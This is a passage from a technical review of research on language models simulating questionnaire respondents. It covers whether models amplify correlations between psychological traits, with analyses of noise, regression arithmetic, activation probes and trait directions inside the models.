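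The main evidence for noise filtering is that the models' answers are more internally consistent than people's. Their alpha averaged 0.87, compared with 0.75 for the participants, and was higher on 16 of 18 subscales. When Liu and colleagues corrected the human correlations for attenuation, but not the models', all the models' slopes clustered around 1.

They also looked at a subgroup of 309 participants who hadn't rushed through any of the questionnaires. The correlations among the Big Five were stronger in this group, with a slope of 1.08 against the full sample. This increase would be expected if noise weakens correlations, but it is small next to 1.42. The full effect of noise could be larger, since attentive people make errors too.

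In a third analysis, Liu and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to a set of predictions, and the slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12. They call this "near-causal" support for their account. However, the predictions came from a linear regression trained on the participants' data, not from a language model. Independent noise would also weaken the correlations of any predictions, whatever had made those correlations strong.

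The alphas allow a rough check of how much noise filtering could explain. In the main comparison, each of the model's correlations pairs a participant's real Big Five score with a predicted score. The real score contains the same error as in the human matrix, so the model can only leave out the error in the other score. If that score has a reliability of 0.75 in people, removing its error entirely would multiply the correlation by 1/√0.75, or 1.15. For two predicted scales, removing both errors would multiply it by 1/0.75, or 1.33. Gemini's slopes in these two comparisons were 1.42 and 1.41. These limits are approximate because they use an average reliability, but 1.42 is well above 1.15. The full correction brings the slopes down to about 1 partly because it also corrects for error in the Big Five scores, which is still present in the model's correlations.

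### The dispute over corrected slopes

Hsu and colleagues corrected the human correlations in the same way and got a different result. For their models with at least 7 billion parameters, the slopes stayed between 1.19 and 1.39. They suggest the design may explain the difference, since their rotating input covers relations between traits that Big Five answers don't directly constrain.

An earlier conference abstract by Hsu and colleagues stated without qualification that amplification survives the correction. The November 2026 paper restricts this claim to the matrix of the seven whole questionnaires. With all 16 subscales, the corrected slopes are between 0.62 and 0.92, which would mean that the models make traits look *less* related than they are. The paper also gives results for subscales above a minimum alpha:

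| Scores included | Pairs | Range of corrected slopes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 subscales | 116–120 | 0.62–0.92 | 0.79 |
| 12 subscales with alpha of at least 0.60 | 62–66 | 0.78–1.05 | 0.92 |
| 9 subscales with alpha of at least 0.70 | 36 | 0.80–1.05 | 0.94 |
| 5 subscales with alpha of at least 0.80 | 10 | 1.22–1.36 | 1.30 |
| Seven whole questionnaires | 21 | 1.19–1.39 | 1.26 |

The low slopes in the first row come largely from the two-item Big Five subscales, four of which have alphas between 0.30 and 0.60. Suppose agreeableness (alpha 0.30) correlates at 0.30 with peace of mind (alpha 0.92). The correction raises this correlation to 0.57. But alpha is unstable for two items and probably underestimates the reliability of these subscales, and the questionnaire's developers intended researchers to assess reliability by testing people twice. If agreeableness had a retest reliability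 of, say, 0.70, the corrected correlation would be 0.37. Alphas that are too low therefore inflate the corrected human correlations and reduce the models' slopes.

This is a good reason to distrust the range of 0.62 to 0.92, but it is weak evidence for the range of 1.19 to 1.39. Among subscales with an alpha of at least 0.70, a common standard for acceptable reliability, the mean slope is still 0.94. It rises above 1 only at the last cut, which leaves ten pairs. Each cut also changes which traits are compared, so the increase may not be due to better reliability estimates.

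The matrix of whole questionnaires has a different problem. It uses a single alpha for the Big Five questionnaire, whose ten items cover five different traits. The affect questionnaire has no reversed items, so a total over all 20 would add a person's enthusiasm to their distress. Correlations between such totals are hard to interpret as relations between constructs, and alpha is a poor measure of reliability for a total that mixes constructs. It is therefore unclear from the student data whether amplification remains after the correction.

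### What a prediction leaves out

A third explanation comes from arithmetic, not from either study. In an earlier example, loneliness and life satisfaction correlated at only −0.5 in people, but a straight-line prediction of life satisfaction from a loneliness score correlated at −1 with that score. Something similar happens when the prediction uses several inputs.

Suppose a least-squares regression predicts life satisfaction, y, from 20 loneliness answers. Call the prediction ŷ. The multiple correlation, R, is the correlation between ŷ and y. Let x be one of the inputs, or a weighted sum of them such as the loneliness score, and put x and y on scales where each has a standard deviation of 1. The part of y that the regression misses, y − ŷ, is uncorrelated with every input. So ŷ has the same covariance with x as y does, which is r(y,x). But ŷ varies less than y, with a standard deviation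 of R. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations gives

$$r(\hat{y},x) = \frac{r(y,x)}{R}$$

With r = 0.30 and R = 0.50, the correlation between prediction and input is 0.60. Unless the prediction is perfect, R is below 1 and every nonzero correlation gets stronger. If R were the same for all targets, the predictions would reproduce the human pattern perfectly, with a slope of 1/R.

A model can amplify correlations in this way without estimating loneliness. A regression with a separate weight from every loneliness item to every life-satisfaction item would amplify them too. Any predictor that gives the expected answer for someone with these inputs will do the same, whether or not it represents traits.

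Noise filtering removes only random error, while an expected answer also leaves out real differences between people that the inputs don't predict. Suppose life-satisfaction scores have a reliability of 0.75 and the inputs predict them with R = 0.50. Then 25% of the variance is random error, 25% is predictable, and the remaining 50% is real differences that the inputs don't predict, perhaps because they come from health or income.

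The models' high alphas also fit this explanation. A person's answers to two life-satisfaction items may differ because one item reminds them of something. A model that predicts both answers from the same inputs doesn't reproduce such differences, so its predictions correlate more strongly than people's answers do.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models profiles of real Lithuanian employees, with details such as age, education and job role but no questionnaire answers, and had the models fill in questionnaires about work. The models' alphas were high, exceeding the employees' in 79% of comparisons. The models' answers to a typical item also varied about half as much between respondents as the employees' did. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the higher alphas to this compression. But compression alone can't be the cause, since halving every answer's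 distance from the mean leaves all correlations, and therefore alpha, unchanged. The effect on alpha depends on which part of the variation disappears.

Two of their comparisons point to the loss of individual differences. When they averaged the 37 models' answers for each profile, the result resembled the human data less than any single model's answers did. They also fitted a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that draws simulated answers with realistic frequencies and correlations, to other employees' answers. It scored 0.82 for overall similarity, about the same as the best language model's 0.81. Because the copula draws complete sets of answers instead of predicting averages, it keeps the variation that a profile can't predict.

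### Checking the arithmetic against trained baselines

If amplification comes from predicting expected answers, ordinary statistical methods should show it too. The linear regression in Liu and colleagues' noise experiment learned from the participants' own noisy answers, yet it had a slope of 1.55, higher than Gemini's. The slope fell as they added noise back, which is equally consistent with noise filtering and with the arithmetic above.

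Another baseline, k-nearest neighbours, predicts a person's answers by averaging those of the participants with the most similar Big Five answers. Its slope was lower than that of every language model. This is consistent with the arithmetic, because an average over a few neighbours retains much of what is peculiar to them. With a single neighbour, the prediction would be another person's real answers, with all their usual variation.

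The baseline built on similarity of wording had a slope of 0.99, which Liu and colleagues interpret as no amplification. But an imperfect match to the human pattern lowers the slope. The baseline's R² of 0.52 corresponds to a correlation of 0.72 with the human pattern, and dividing the slope by this correlation gives 1.37. Its correlations were therefore about 1.4 times as spread out as the human ones, close to Gemini's 1.5. So even a simple predictor that gets much of the pattern wrong can produce correlations that are too extreme.

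The arithmetic could also explain why slope and accuracy are closely linked. Suppose each model's prediction is the least-squares prediction plus variation unrelated to the person. This variation lowers the prediction's correlation with the inputs and its correlation with the person's real answers by the same factor. Slope and accuracy should then be proportional, and if R is similar across targets, their ratio should be about 1/R².

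In all 15 combinations of model and input that Liu and colleagues report, the slope is 3.6 to 3.9 times the average correlation with people's real scores. This implies an R of about 0.52, a plausible ceiling for models that reached 0.37 to 0.44 from the Big Five answers alone. The same link between slope and accuracy would appear among predictors that differ only in how much irrelevant variation they add, though Liu and colleagues take it as a sign that amplification isn't an incidental artifact.

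The calculation is slightly different for correlations between two predicted scales, because the regression misses part of both. Suppose two scales correlate at 0.40 in people, the inputs account for 0.20 of that 0.40, and R is 0.50 for each scale. The predictions then correlate at 0.20/(0.50 × 0.50), or 0.80. We should therefore expect amplification among predicted scales too, though its size depends on how much of their relation the inputs capture.

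### Where language models depart from least squares

A language model doesn't learn its weights from the participants, so it can weight an input too heavily, too lightly, or in the wrong direction. The smallest instruct models that Hsu and colleagues tested had slopes of about 0.5, which a least-squares predictor couldn't have. These models' answers must vary between students in ways that don't follow the relations found in people, for example because the models react to irrelevant details of the prompt.

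Using the most probable digit instead of the probability-weighted average is another departure, but it seems to make little difference. In the check on 50 students with Qwen 14B Instruct, switching to the average changed the slope from 1.40 to 1.50 without questionnaire names and from 1.33 to 1.34 with chat formatting.

Relations that are absent in people are harder to explain. Dividing a correlation of zero by R, or by the square root of the product of two reliabilities, still gives zero, so neither account can produce the positive intercepts that Hsu and colleagues found. In seven chains that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested, where one variable might affect a second through a third, the employees' data showed no detectable indirect effect. The models' pooled answers showed a significant indirect effect in four of the seven. Some real effects may have been too small to detect with 263 employees,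 and amplification could have made them visible. But the models also blurred subscales that people distinguish. By a standard criterion, 67% of pairs of subscales within a questionnaire were too similar in the models' answers, compared with 33% in the employees'.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize that a model may reduce a profile to one general direction, such as "hardworking", and answer several subscales from it. If they are right, the model forms a summary of the person, but a cruder one than a set of separate trait estimates.

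Models can also exaggerate differences between groups. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the demographic and political profiles of respondents to American opinion surveys. The models' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's, and the gap between the average answers of Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide. Noise filtering and least squares can leave out variation around the two group averages, but this doesn't move the averages apart, so neither explains the wider gap. These models apparently gave party too much weight. Party is an unusually prominent cue in political surveys, so models may not exaggerate the effects of loneliness as much.

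### Telling the explanations apart

Drawing each answer independently at random from the model's probabilities could test these explanations by making the answers vary as much as people's, but it wouldn't reproduce lasting differences between people. Independent draws add a new random deviation to every item, which acts like measurement error and partly averages out over a subscale.

Bang and colleagues' models already drew answers at random, and raising the randomness weakened the excessive correlations. But on their main model, Qwen3.8-27B, this and similar remedies reduced the consistency of repeated answers to between 33% and 59% of the human level. Simulated respondents moved to the opposite side of the scale in 15% to 18% of cases, compared with 8% for real people over ten days. When they made the answers about as consistent as people's, correlations between unrelated issues were again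 at least 1.6 times too strong.

Giving each simulated person stable leanings, such as being more conservative on climate policy than others in their party, worked better. At 95% of human consistency, correlations between unrelated issues were only 1.10 times the human value. This suggests that the missing variation in opinion surveys is mostly stable individual differences rather than random error. The balance between the two may be different in the psychometric task, because 20 questionnaire answers contain much more information about a person than a demographic profile.

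For that task, researchers could compare the scores' spread and covariances as well as their correlations. The table continues the example with a reliability of 0.75, R = 0.50 and a human correlation of 0.30. The last column shows the correlation after adding back the 25% of variance that is random error. In the last row, the model gives every input 1.5 times the influence it should have.

| Explanation | SD of scores | Covariance with input | Correlation with input | After adding error |
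|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | |
| Noise filtering | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Expected answers | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Expected answers, exaggerated | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Adding measurement error brings the correlation back to the human value only if noise filtering is the whole explanation. The last two rows have the same correlation with the input but different covariances, so a correlation matrix isn't enough to distinguish them. Both research teams could use the answers they already have to check whether predicted life satisfaction falls by more points for each point of loneliness than it does in people.

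A further experiment would give the model several of a student's questionnaires instead of one. If the model is filtering out noise, the slope should stay about the same, because the reliability of the target scale doesn't change. If the model is giving expected answers, the extra information should increase R and bring the slope closer to 1. For the example pair, raising R from 0.50 to 0.75 would lower the model's correlation from 0.60 to 0.40.

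## Can a person's unseen test scores be read from the model's activations?

Hsu and colleagues recorded the model's activations just before each answer and tried to predict the student's real scores from them. They used activations because answers alone can't show whether the model estimates a student's traits. A predictor that makes no such estimate could produce the same correlation matrix.

### How the probe works

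The prompts come from the cross-persona task, for example a student's 20 loneliness answers followed by the statement "I am satisfied with my life". For each of the 272 students, the researchers record the residual stream at the last token after a chosen layer, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama 8B. The statement is the same for every student, so the 272 lists differ only because the loneliness answers differ.

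They then train a probe to predict each student's real answer to the statement. With 4,096 weights to set and fewer than 272 students to learn from, ordinary least squares could fit the training students perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Ridge regression reduces this problem by penalizing large weights. If hᵢ is student i's activation and yᵢ is the student's real answer, both measured from their averages, it chooses the weights w that minimize

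$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot h_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error and the second is the penalty. A larger λ gives smaller weights and usually pulls the predictions closer to the average.

The researchers use five-fold cross-validation to test the probe on students it hasn't seen. They divide the students into five groups of about 54, train the probe on four groups, and predict the scores of the fifth. They repeat this until every student has a prediction from a probe trained only on other students.

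Hsu and colleagues used the first two items of each subscale as targets, or 22 to 30 items for each input questionnaire. They averaged the predicted answers within each subscale, reversing scores where necessary, and correlated the predicted subscale scores across students. This gives another 16 × 16 matrix to compare with the human one.

They also used probes to predict subscale scores directly, testing 96 combinations of an input questionnaire and a target subscale from a different questionnaire. For Llama 8B Instruct, 78 of the 96 predictions were statistically significant, compared with about five expected by chance. The predicted scores correlated with the real ones at 0.29 on average, which means they explained about 8% of the variance. With 272 students, a correlation of about 0.12 is already significant, so the 78 significant results show that some information is readable, but not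 that there is much of it.

### Readout attenuation

The slopes varied much less across models for the probe's correlations than for the models' own answers. The pattern correlation in the table compares the probe's matrix with the human one.

| Model | Probe slope | Probe pattern correlation | Slope of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B Instruct | 1.47 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Llama 1B Instruct | 1.44 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
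| Qwen 3B Instruct | 1.38 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3B Instruct | 1.63 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 1.65 | 0.82 | 1.41 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 1.70 | 0.83 | 1.35 |
| Llama 8B Base | 1.63 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 14B Instruct | 1.77 | 0.84 | 1.53 |
| Qwen 14B Base | 1.70 | 0.82 | 1.28 |

Hsu and colleagues call the difference between the two slopes readout attenuation. It is 0.95 for the smallest Qwen model and 0.24 for the largest instruct one. Base models and their instruct versions have nearly the same probe slopes, but the base models' answers have lower slopes. The name suggests that a model holds strong relations between traits internally and loses part of them when it answers. Hsu and colleagues concluded roughly this in their conference abstract, where they attributed the differences in output mainly to how the representations are read out. The November paper is more careful. It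 uses the term as a label for a measured difference between two procedures and says the measurements don't identify its cause.

A probe can predict fractional scores such as 3.7, while the main analysis of the models' answers records only whole digits. When Hsu and colleagues rounded the probe's predictions to whole numbers, the average slope over the nine models fell from 1.60 to 0.71. The average slope for the models' own answers was 1.01. For Qwen 14B Instruct, the probe's slope is 1.77 before rounding and 0.97 after it, and the slope for the model's answers is 1.53. So whether this model's output weakens or strengthens the relations found by the probe depends on whether the probe's predictions are rounded.

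Rounding has such a large effect because a modestly accurate probe makes predictions close to the average. Suppose students' answers to an item average 4 with a standard deviation of 1.4, and the probe's predictions correlate with them at 0.29. If the predictions are well calibrated, their standard deviation is only 0.29 × 1.4, or about 0.4. Nearly four fifths of the predictions then fall between 3.5 and 4.5, and all of these round to 4. A language model can answer 2 for one student and 6 for another even on weak evidence, so rounded probe predictions imitate its answers poorly.

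A fairer comparison would leave the probe's predictions unchanged and use the probability-weighted average of the model's digits. In the check on 50 students with the standard prompt, this gave Qwen 14B Instruct a slope of 1.44, still below the probe's 1.77 for the full sample. Rounding is therefore unlikely to explain this model's gap. Hsu and colleagues ran the check only on Qwen 14B Instruct. It would be more useful for the smallest models, which have much larger gaps, because their most probable digit may hardly change from student to student even when the probabilities do.

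### Shuffled students, penalties and layers

A probe with thousands of weights might find a pattern in any data. To test this, Hsu and colleagues shuffled which activation belonged to which student. Over ten shuffles with Llama 8B Instruct, the slope averaged 0.25, compared with 1.70 without shuffling. They also shuffled the students' scores 100 times and had the probe predict subscales directly. The slope averaged 0.70 across these shuffles and never reached the 1.96 obtained with the real scores.

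These checks show that the result depends on information about individual students. But the slopes after shuffling aren't zero, which is odd if the activations no longer contain information about the students. Ridge regression may explain this. When the probe predicts both loneliness and life satisfaction from the same activations, and the two scores are negatively correlated among the training students, the two sets of weights tend to point in opposite directions, even if the activations are pure noise. The predictions for new students are then negatively correlated too. Some of the human correlation pattern can therefore enter the probe's matrix through the training scores rather than through the language model.

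The slope also depends on the strength of the penalty. With the same activations from Llama 8B Instruct, it was 0.98 at λ = 0.01, 1.81 at λ = 100 and 0.44 at λ = 10,000. Hsu and colleagues point out that it stayed above 1.5 for λ between 1 and 100, the range that cross-validation selects, which is a good reply to the worry that they picked a convenient penalty. However, changing the penalty moves this one model's slope much more than the slopes differ across the nine models (1.38 to 1.77), so the slope reflects the probe at least as much as the network.

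The researchers chose each model's layer after seeing the results, which could have inflated the reported slopes. The choice probably made little difference, because slopes were similar across layers in the six models where they tried several. Slopes in these models were 1.35 to 1.60 in the earliest layer sampled, peaked at 1.63 to 1.77, and were still above 1.5 in the last. The sampled layers run from the middle of the network towards the end, so we can't tell from them where the information first reaches the last token.

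Hsu and colleagues also compared the probe's matrix with the matrix from the same model's answers, keeping track of which questionnaire was the input. Across 21 pairs of questionnaires, the two matrices correlated at 0.94 for Llama 8B Instruct and 0.84 for Qwen 14B Base. Since both matrices resemble the human one, they would resemble each other even if the model never used the information the probe picks up.

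### How much the probe inflates slopes

Hsu and colleagues ran the probing method on artificial data to find out how much of the slope comes from the method itself. They generated 16 scores for each of 272 imaginary students, with the same correlations as in the human matrix. To imitate an activation, they randomly mixed each student's scores into a long list of numbers and added noise. These artificial activations contain no amplification, so a neutral method should return a slope of 1.

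The slope was above 1 in every condition. For lists of 4,096 numbers, it was 1.04 when the signal had ten times the variance of the noise, 1.14 when the two variances were equal, and 1.54 when the noise had ten times the variance of the signal. The pattern of correlations was recovered almost perfectly in all conditions, with a pattern correlation of at least 0.97. In a further simulation with questionnaire items, the average slope was 1.29, and it tended to be higher for subscales with fewer or less reliable items. The simulated subscales had at least three items and an alpha of at least 0.60. The real probe used two items per subscale, and some of the real subscales have an alpha below 0.60, so the slope could be more inflated in the actual experiment.

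This kind of inflation is well known in statistics, where researchers often fill in missing data with predicted values. The predictions strengthen correlations because they leave out whatever the inputs can't predict. Van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, simulated two variables that correlated at 0.48 and replaced half the values of one with regression predictions, which raised the correlation to 0.60. When the variables were more closely related, the correlation rose only from 0.87 to about 0.90. Adding random noise of the right size to the predictions restored the original correlations in both cases.

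Hsu and colleagues tried to subtract the inflation separately for each model. They needed to know how noisy each model's activations are, and as a proxy they used the reliability ρ of the model's trait directions, which measures how well estimates of the same direction from separate parts of the data agree. They converted ρ to a signal-to-noise ratio, ρ/(1 − ρ), and took the slope that the artificial data gave at that ratio as the model's baseline. The baselines ranged from 1.11 for Qwen 14B Instruct to 1.48 for Qwen 3B Instruct. Subtracting them left adjusted slopes between −0.09 and +0.66, with an average of 0.27.

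The researchers call these values approximate because the reliability comes from a different experiment with artificial, extreme personas. How consistently a model separates a very lonely character from one who isn't lonely at all may differ from how precisely it records real students' answers. The adjustment also increases the difference between the probe slopes of Qwen 14B Instruct and Qwen 3B Instruct from 0.39 to about 0.75, and nearly half of the adjusted difference comes from the baselines.

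The artificial data also differ from the real activations in a more basic way. Each artificial activation contains all 16 scores, including the one the probe has to predict. A real activation contains at best what the loneliness answers in the prompt imply about life satisfaction. Real targets are therefore much harder to predict, as the average correlation of 0.29 confirms, and this increases the inflation. A better simulation would put only the input questionnaire's answers into the artificial activations. That would probably raise the baselines, which might then account for all of the probe's slope.

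Even a perfect correction wouldn't show whether a model exaggerates the relations between traits internally. Suppose one network's estimate of life satisfaction responds twice as strongly to loneliness as another's. A probe trained on students' real scores would give the first estimate half the weight, so both probes would make the same predictions. Training on human scores pulls the probe towards the human relation, whatever the relation inside the network. The probe slopes are therefore weak evidence that trait relations are amplified in the activations, and readout attenuation may not involve any loss between representation and answer.

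### Is the inference in the network or in the probe?

The correlation of 0.29 itself is also open to two readings. Suppose a network makes no inference and only copies the 20 loneliness answers to the last token, each along a direction of its own. If x is the list of answers, the activation is h = Ax, where A has 20 independent columns. Then for any set of weights c on the answers, there are weights w on the activation that give exactly the same result:

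$$w \cdot h = c \cdot x$$

The probe can therefore learn the linear formula that best predicts life satisfaction from loneliness among the training students. It would then predict life satisfaction even if the network computed nothing about it, because the probe learned the relation from human data.

Models certainly encode the contents of a prompt well. In a separate test, Hsu and colleagues wrote 243 artificial Big Five profiles and used probes to predict the trait levels from the activations of Qwen 14B Instruct. The predictions correlated with the levels set in the prompt at 0.996 on average, far above the 0.29 for scores that the prompt doesn't contain, although the 0.29 comes from a different model, Llama 8B Instruct. The shuffling checks can't settle the question either, because assigning an activation to the wrong student also removes any copy of that student's answers.

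The small models fit this explanation well. The answers of Qwen 0.5B Instruct have a slope of only 0.52, but its probe slope is 1.47. If the probe supplies the human correlations, its results should depend mainly on how completely the activation records the prompt, which even a small model may do adequately. Probe slopes should then be similar in all nine models and differ little between base and instruct versions, as the table shows. The similarity is clearer when each probe slope is divided by its pattern correlation, which gives the spread of the probe's correlations relative to the human ones. This ratio is between 1.7 and 2.1 in every model, and it is 2.0 in both the smallest model and Qwen 7B Instruct.

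The stored-answer explanation predicts the similarity between models and needs fewer assumptions than the alternative, in which small models estimate traits but fail to turn the estimates into suitable digits. The present results don't rule out that alternative, but it requires assuming that a model with 0.5 billion parameters infers traits about as well as one with 14 billion.

The attention heads may bring a summary of the loneliness answers to the last token instead of 20 separate values. Researchers could check this by training probes to recover the individual answers from the same activation. If the probes could recover the loneliness total but not the separate answers, the network would have condensed the questionnaire, as expected if it forms a single estimate of loneliness. The test with 243 profiles doesn't settle this, because its probes predict whole traits, not individual answers.

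### Comparison with the raw answers

A ridge regression that predicts life satisfaction directly from the 20 loneliness answers, with the same students and the same five folds, is the most useful missing comparison and the easiest to run. Without this baseline, we can't tell whether 0.29 is high or low. The nearest available figure is from Liu and colleagues, whose linear regression on raw Big Five answers had a slope of 1.55, in the middle of the probe slopes for the nine models. But the participants and questionnaires were different, so this only shows that slopes of this size don't require a language model.

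If the activations predicted unseen scores better than the raw answers did, it would be unclear what that showed. Researchers who study how networks represent grammar have debated a similar question. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a successful probe shows that a representation encodes grammatical structure or that the probe has "just learned the task". Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, called this a false dichotomy. They argued that if probing is meant to measure how much information a representation contains, one should use the most accurate probe available, however much it has to learn. But because a representation can't contain more information than its input, they also saw a need for a clearer definition of how easy the information is to extract.

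The argument of Pimentel and colleagues implies that if a probe on the activations predicts the students' life satisfaction better than a regression on their raw answers, this shows only that the information is easier to extract from the activations. A ridge regression on the 20 answers has to learn from about 218 training students how each answer relates to life satisfaction. If the network has already combined the answers into a good estimate, a probe on its activations has less to learn, so its advantage should be greatest with very few training students, say 30. If both methods need the same number of students to predict equally well, the activations give no evidence of an inference beyond what the probe learns.

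The choice of baseline can change a conclusion considerably. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information BERT, an earlier language model, provides about a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. BERT provided more information than a control based on the word's identity alone in only five of eleven languages. Deas and McKeown use a similar word-only baseline for traits. The questionnaire task allows a stricter baseline because its entire input is a few numbers.

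### Random labels and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang's solution was the control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "cat" might always belong to category 17, and trained a probe to predict these labels. Since the labels have no linguistic meaning, the probe can succeed only by memorizing them. A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the neural network, so the neural network's high accuracy is weaker evidence of what the representation encodes.

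*Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, a review of interpretability methods, takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. That inference would be too strong in the questionnaire task. Random labels work as a control for words because the same word appears in both the training and the test data. Each student appears only once, so a probe can't learn random labels that carry over to other students, and any probe with real information would look selective. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) describes a version for numerical targets, in which researchers shuffle the target values and measure how much smaller the error is with the real ones. The shuffled scores in the study by Hsu and colleagues serve the same purpose and have the same limitation. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that it isn't clear how to extend control tasks beyond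 properties of single words.

A researcher could adapt the idea by inventing meaningless traits. Each student's score on such a trait would be the sum of their answers to the 20 loneliness items, with random positive or negative weights and enough added noise to make the score as hard to predict as life satisfaction. If the network only stores the answers, its activations should predict the invented scores about as well as they predict life satisfaction. If life satisfaction were clearly easier to predict, the activations would emphasise combinations of answers with psychological meaning. The researcher would still need to run the same test on the raw answers, because ridge regression, whatever its input, more easily uses combinations on which students differ a lot, such as the loneliness total.

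Another adaptation would test whether the probe uses more than the loneliness total. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the study shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat these controls by about 0.28 on average in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model. In the questionnaire task, researchers could shuffle life-satisfaction scores among students with similar loneliness totals. If a probe did just as well after this shuffling, it would be using little besides the total.

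An untrained network with the same design would provide another baseline, since its weights are random and it can't have learned anything about loneliness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on trained models with probes on 100 randomly reinitialized versions and argues that only the trained model's advantage over these should count. In one experiment, which tested whether a small model represents the locations of places, trained layers did only slightly better than random layers with the original word embeddings.

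Questionnaire answers are digits, and information about digits survives random layers particularly easily. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that a probe on an untrained language model scored between 0.86 and 0.89 on three kinds of number task. The probe probably learned a value for each number from its token, so the paper doesn't count these scores as evidence that the model compares numbers. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), similarities between inputs also survived random weights to some extent, but a search for features with a coherent meaning succeeded only in trained models. An untrained network would probably also mix up which digit belongs to which item, which matters because some items are reverse-worded. If so, it would be an easier baseline to beat than the raw answers, and beating it would be weaker evidence.

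### Transfer between questionnaires

If a network really estimates life satisfaction, the estimate should be usable whichever questionnaire it came from. A probe trained to predict life satisfaction from activations recorded with loneliness answers in the prompt should then work, without further training, for other students whose prompts contain Big Five answers. A probe that had only learned to combine the stored loneliness answers would be of little use there. Hsu and colleagues already have the activations for this test, because they used every questionnaire as the input in turn, but they trained and tested their probes separately for each one.

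Probes often fail when tested on data sets other than the one they were trained on. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to read language learners' proficiency from a model's activations for their essays, and found that the probes didn't generalize to other collections of essays. A probe can easily learn features that happen to correlate with the target in one data set. For comparison, the study also trained a predictor on only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

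A probe that transfers successfully might be detecting that a high number is coming rather than reading an estimate of life satisfaction, because the activation comes from the position where the model is about to output a digit. Detecting the number would work equally well for any input questionnaire. Reverse-worded items can separate the two possibilities. A contented student should give a high number to "I am satisfied with my life" but a low one to a statement about being dissatisfied. A probe that detects the coming digit would change its prediction from high to low, while one that reads an estimate of life satisfaction would predict the same high score for both statements. The life-satisfaction questionnaire has no reverse-worded items, so researchers would have to run this check with another target, such as loneliness.

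## Are trait directions inside the model arranged as traits are in people?

Hsu and colleagues examined how a network relates traits to one another, which successful probes don't show. They computed a direction for each of the 16 subscales, then compared the angles between the directions with the correlations between students' scores.

### Computing and comparing directions

Chen, Arditi and colleagues developed the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), where they applied it to traits of a model's own character, such as a tendency to flatter. They give a model two opposing instructions, for example to be evil and to avoid harm, and have it answer the same questions under both. Another model scores the answers, and the researchers keep only those that show the intended trait. They average the residual stream over the tokens of each set of answers and subtract one average from the other:

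$$d_k = \bar{h}_k^{\text{high}} - \bar{h}_k^{\text{low}}$$

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual answers, and subtracting removes what the two sets share, such as the topic of the questions.

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert d_j \rVert}$$

The cosine between two trait directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosines for all pairs of traits form a matrix of the same shape as the human correlation matrix. The Mantel correlation is the correlation between the off-diagonal entries of the two matrices.

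Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the directions for loneliness, life satisfaction and extraversion were (−4, 3), (4, 3) and (3, 4). Each has length 5, so the cosine between the first two is (−16 + 9)/25 = −0.28. The human correlations in this table are invented:

| | Correlation in people | Cosine | Cosine after swapping two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness and life satisfaction | −0.40 | −0.28 | 0.96 |
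| Loneliness and extraversion | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Life satisfaction and extraversion | 0.25 | 0.96 | −0.28 |
| Mantel correlation | | 0.997 | −0.77 |

The match is almost perfect even though no cosine equals its human counterpart, because a correlation ignores the overall level and spread of the values. An ordinary significance test would be wrong here because each trait appears in several pairs, so the entries aren't independent. The Mantel test instead shuffles the trait names of one matrix, as in the last column, and counts how often the shuffled matrices match as well as the real ones. Three traits have only six possible orders, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six. Sixteen traits have about 21 trillion orders, and Hsu and colleagues tried 10,000 of them at random.

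### Sixteen directions in fourteen models

Each of their prompts contains answers to all 114 items of the seven questionnaires. For the loneliness direction, the researchers set the loneliness items to the highest answers in half of the prompts and to the lowest in the other half, and fill in the other items at random. The model answers an open question in Chinese, for example about how the person spends a weekend, in up to 128 tokens. Ten random backgrounds and 20 questions give 200 responses per condition, or 6,400 per model across two conditions and 16 subscales.

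Among real students, very lonely people also tend to be dissatisfied with their lives, so a direction computed from their answers would mix the two traits. Here the backgrounds are random, so the life-satisfaction answers in the prompt are independent of the loneliness answers. Any overlap between the two directions must therefore come from how the model interprets the profile and writes about it.

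The Mantel correlation was 0.66 for Qwen 14B Instruct, 0.42 for Qwen 7B Instruct and 0.37 for Llama 8B Instruct, but only 0.03 for Qwen 3B Instruct. None of the seven base models exceeded 0.14, including Qwen 14B Base at 0.13 and Llama 8B Base at −0.06. The correlation for Qwen 14B Instruct stayed between 0.63 and 0.71 when any one subscale was left out. In that model, for example, the directions for positive affect and life satisfaction were similar, as were those for negative affect and loneliness.

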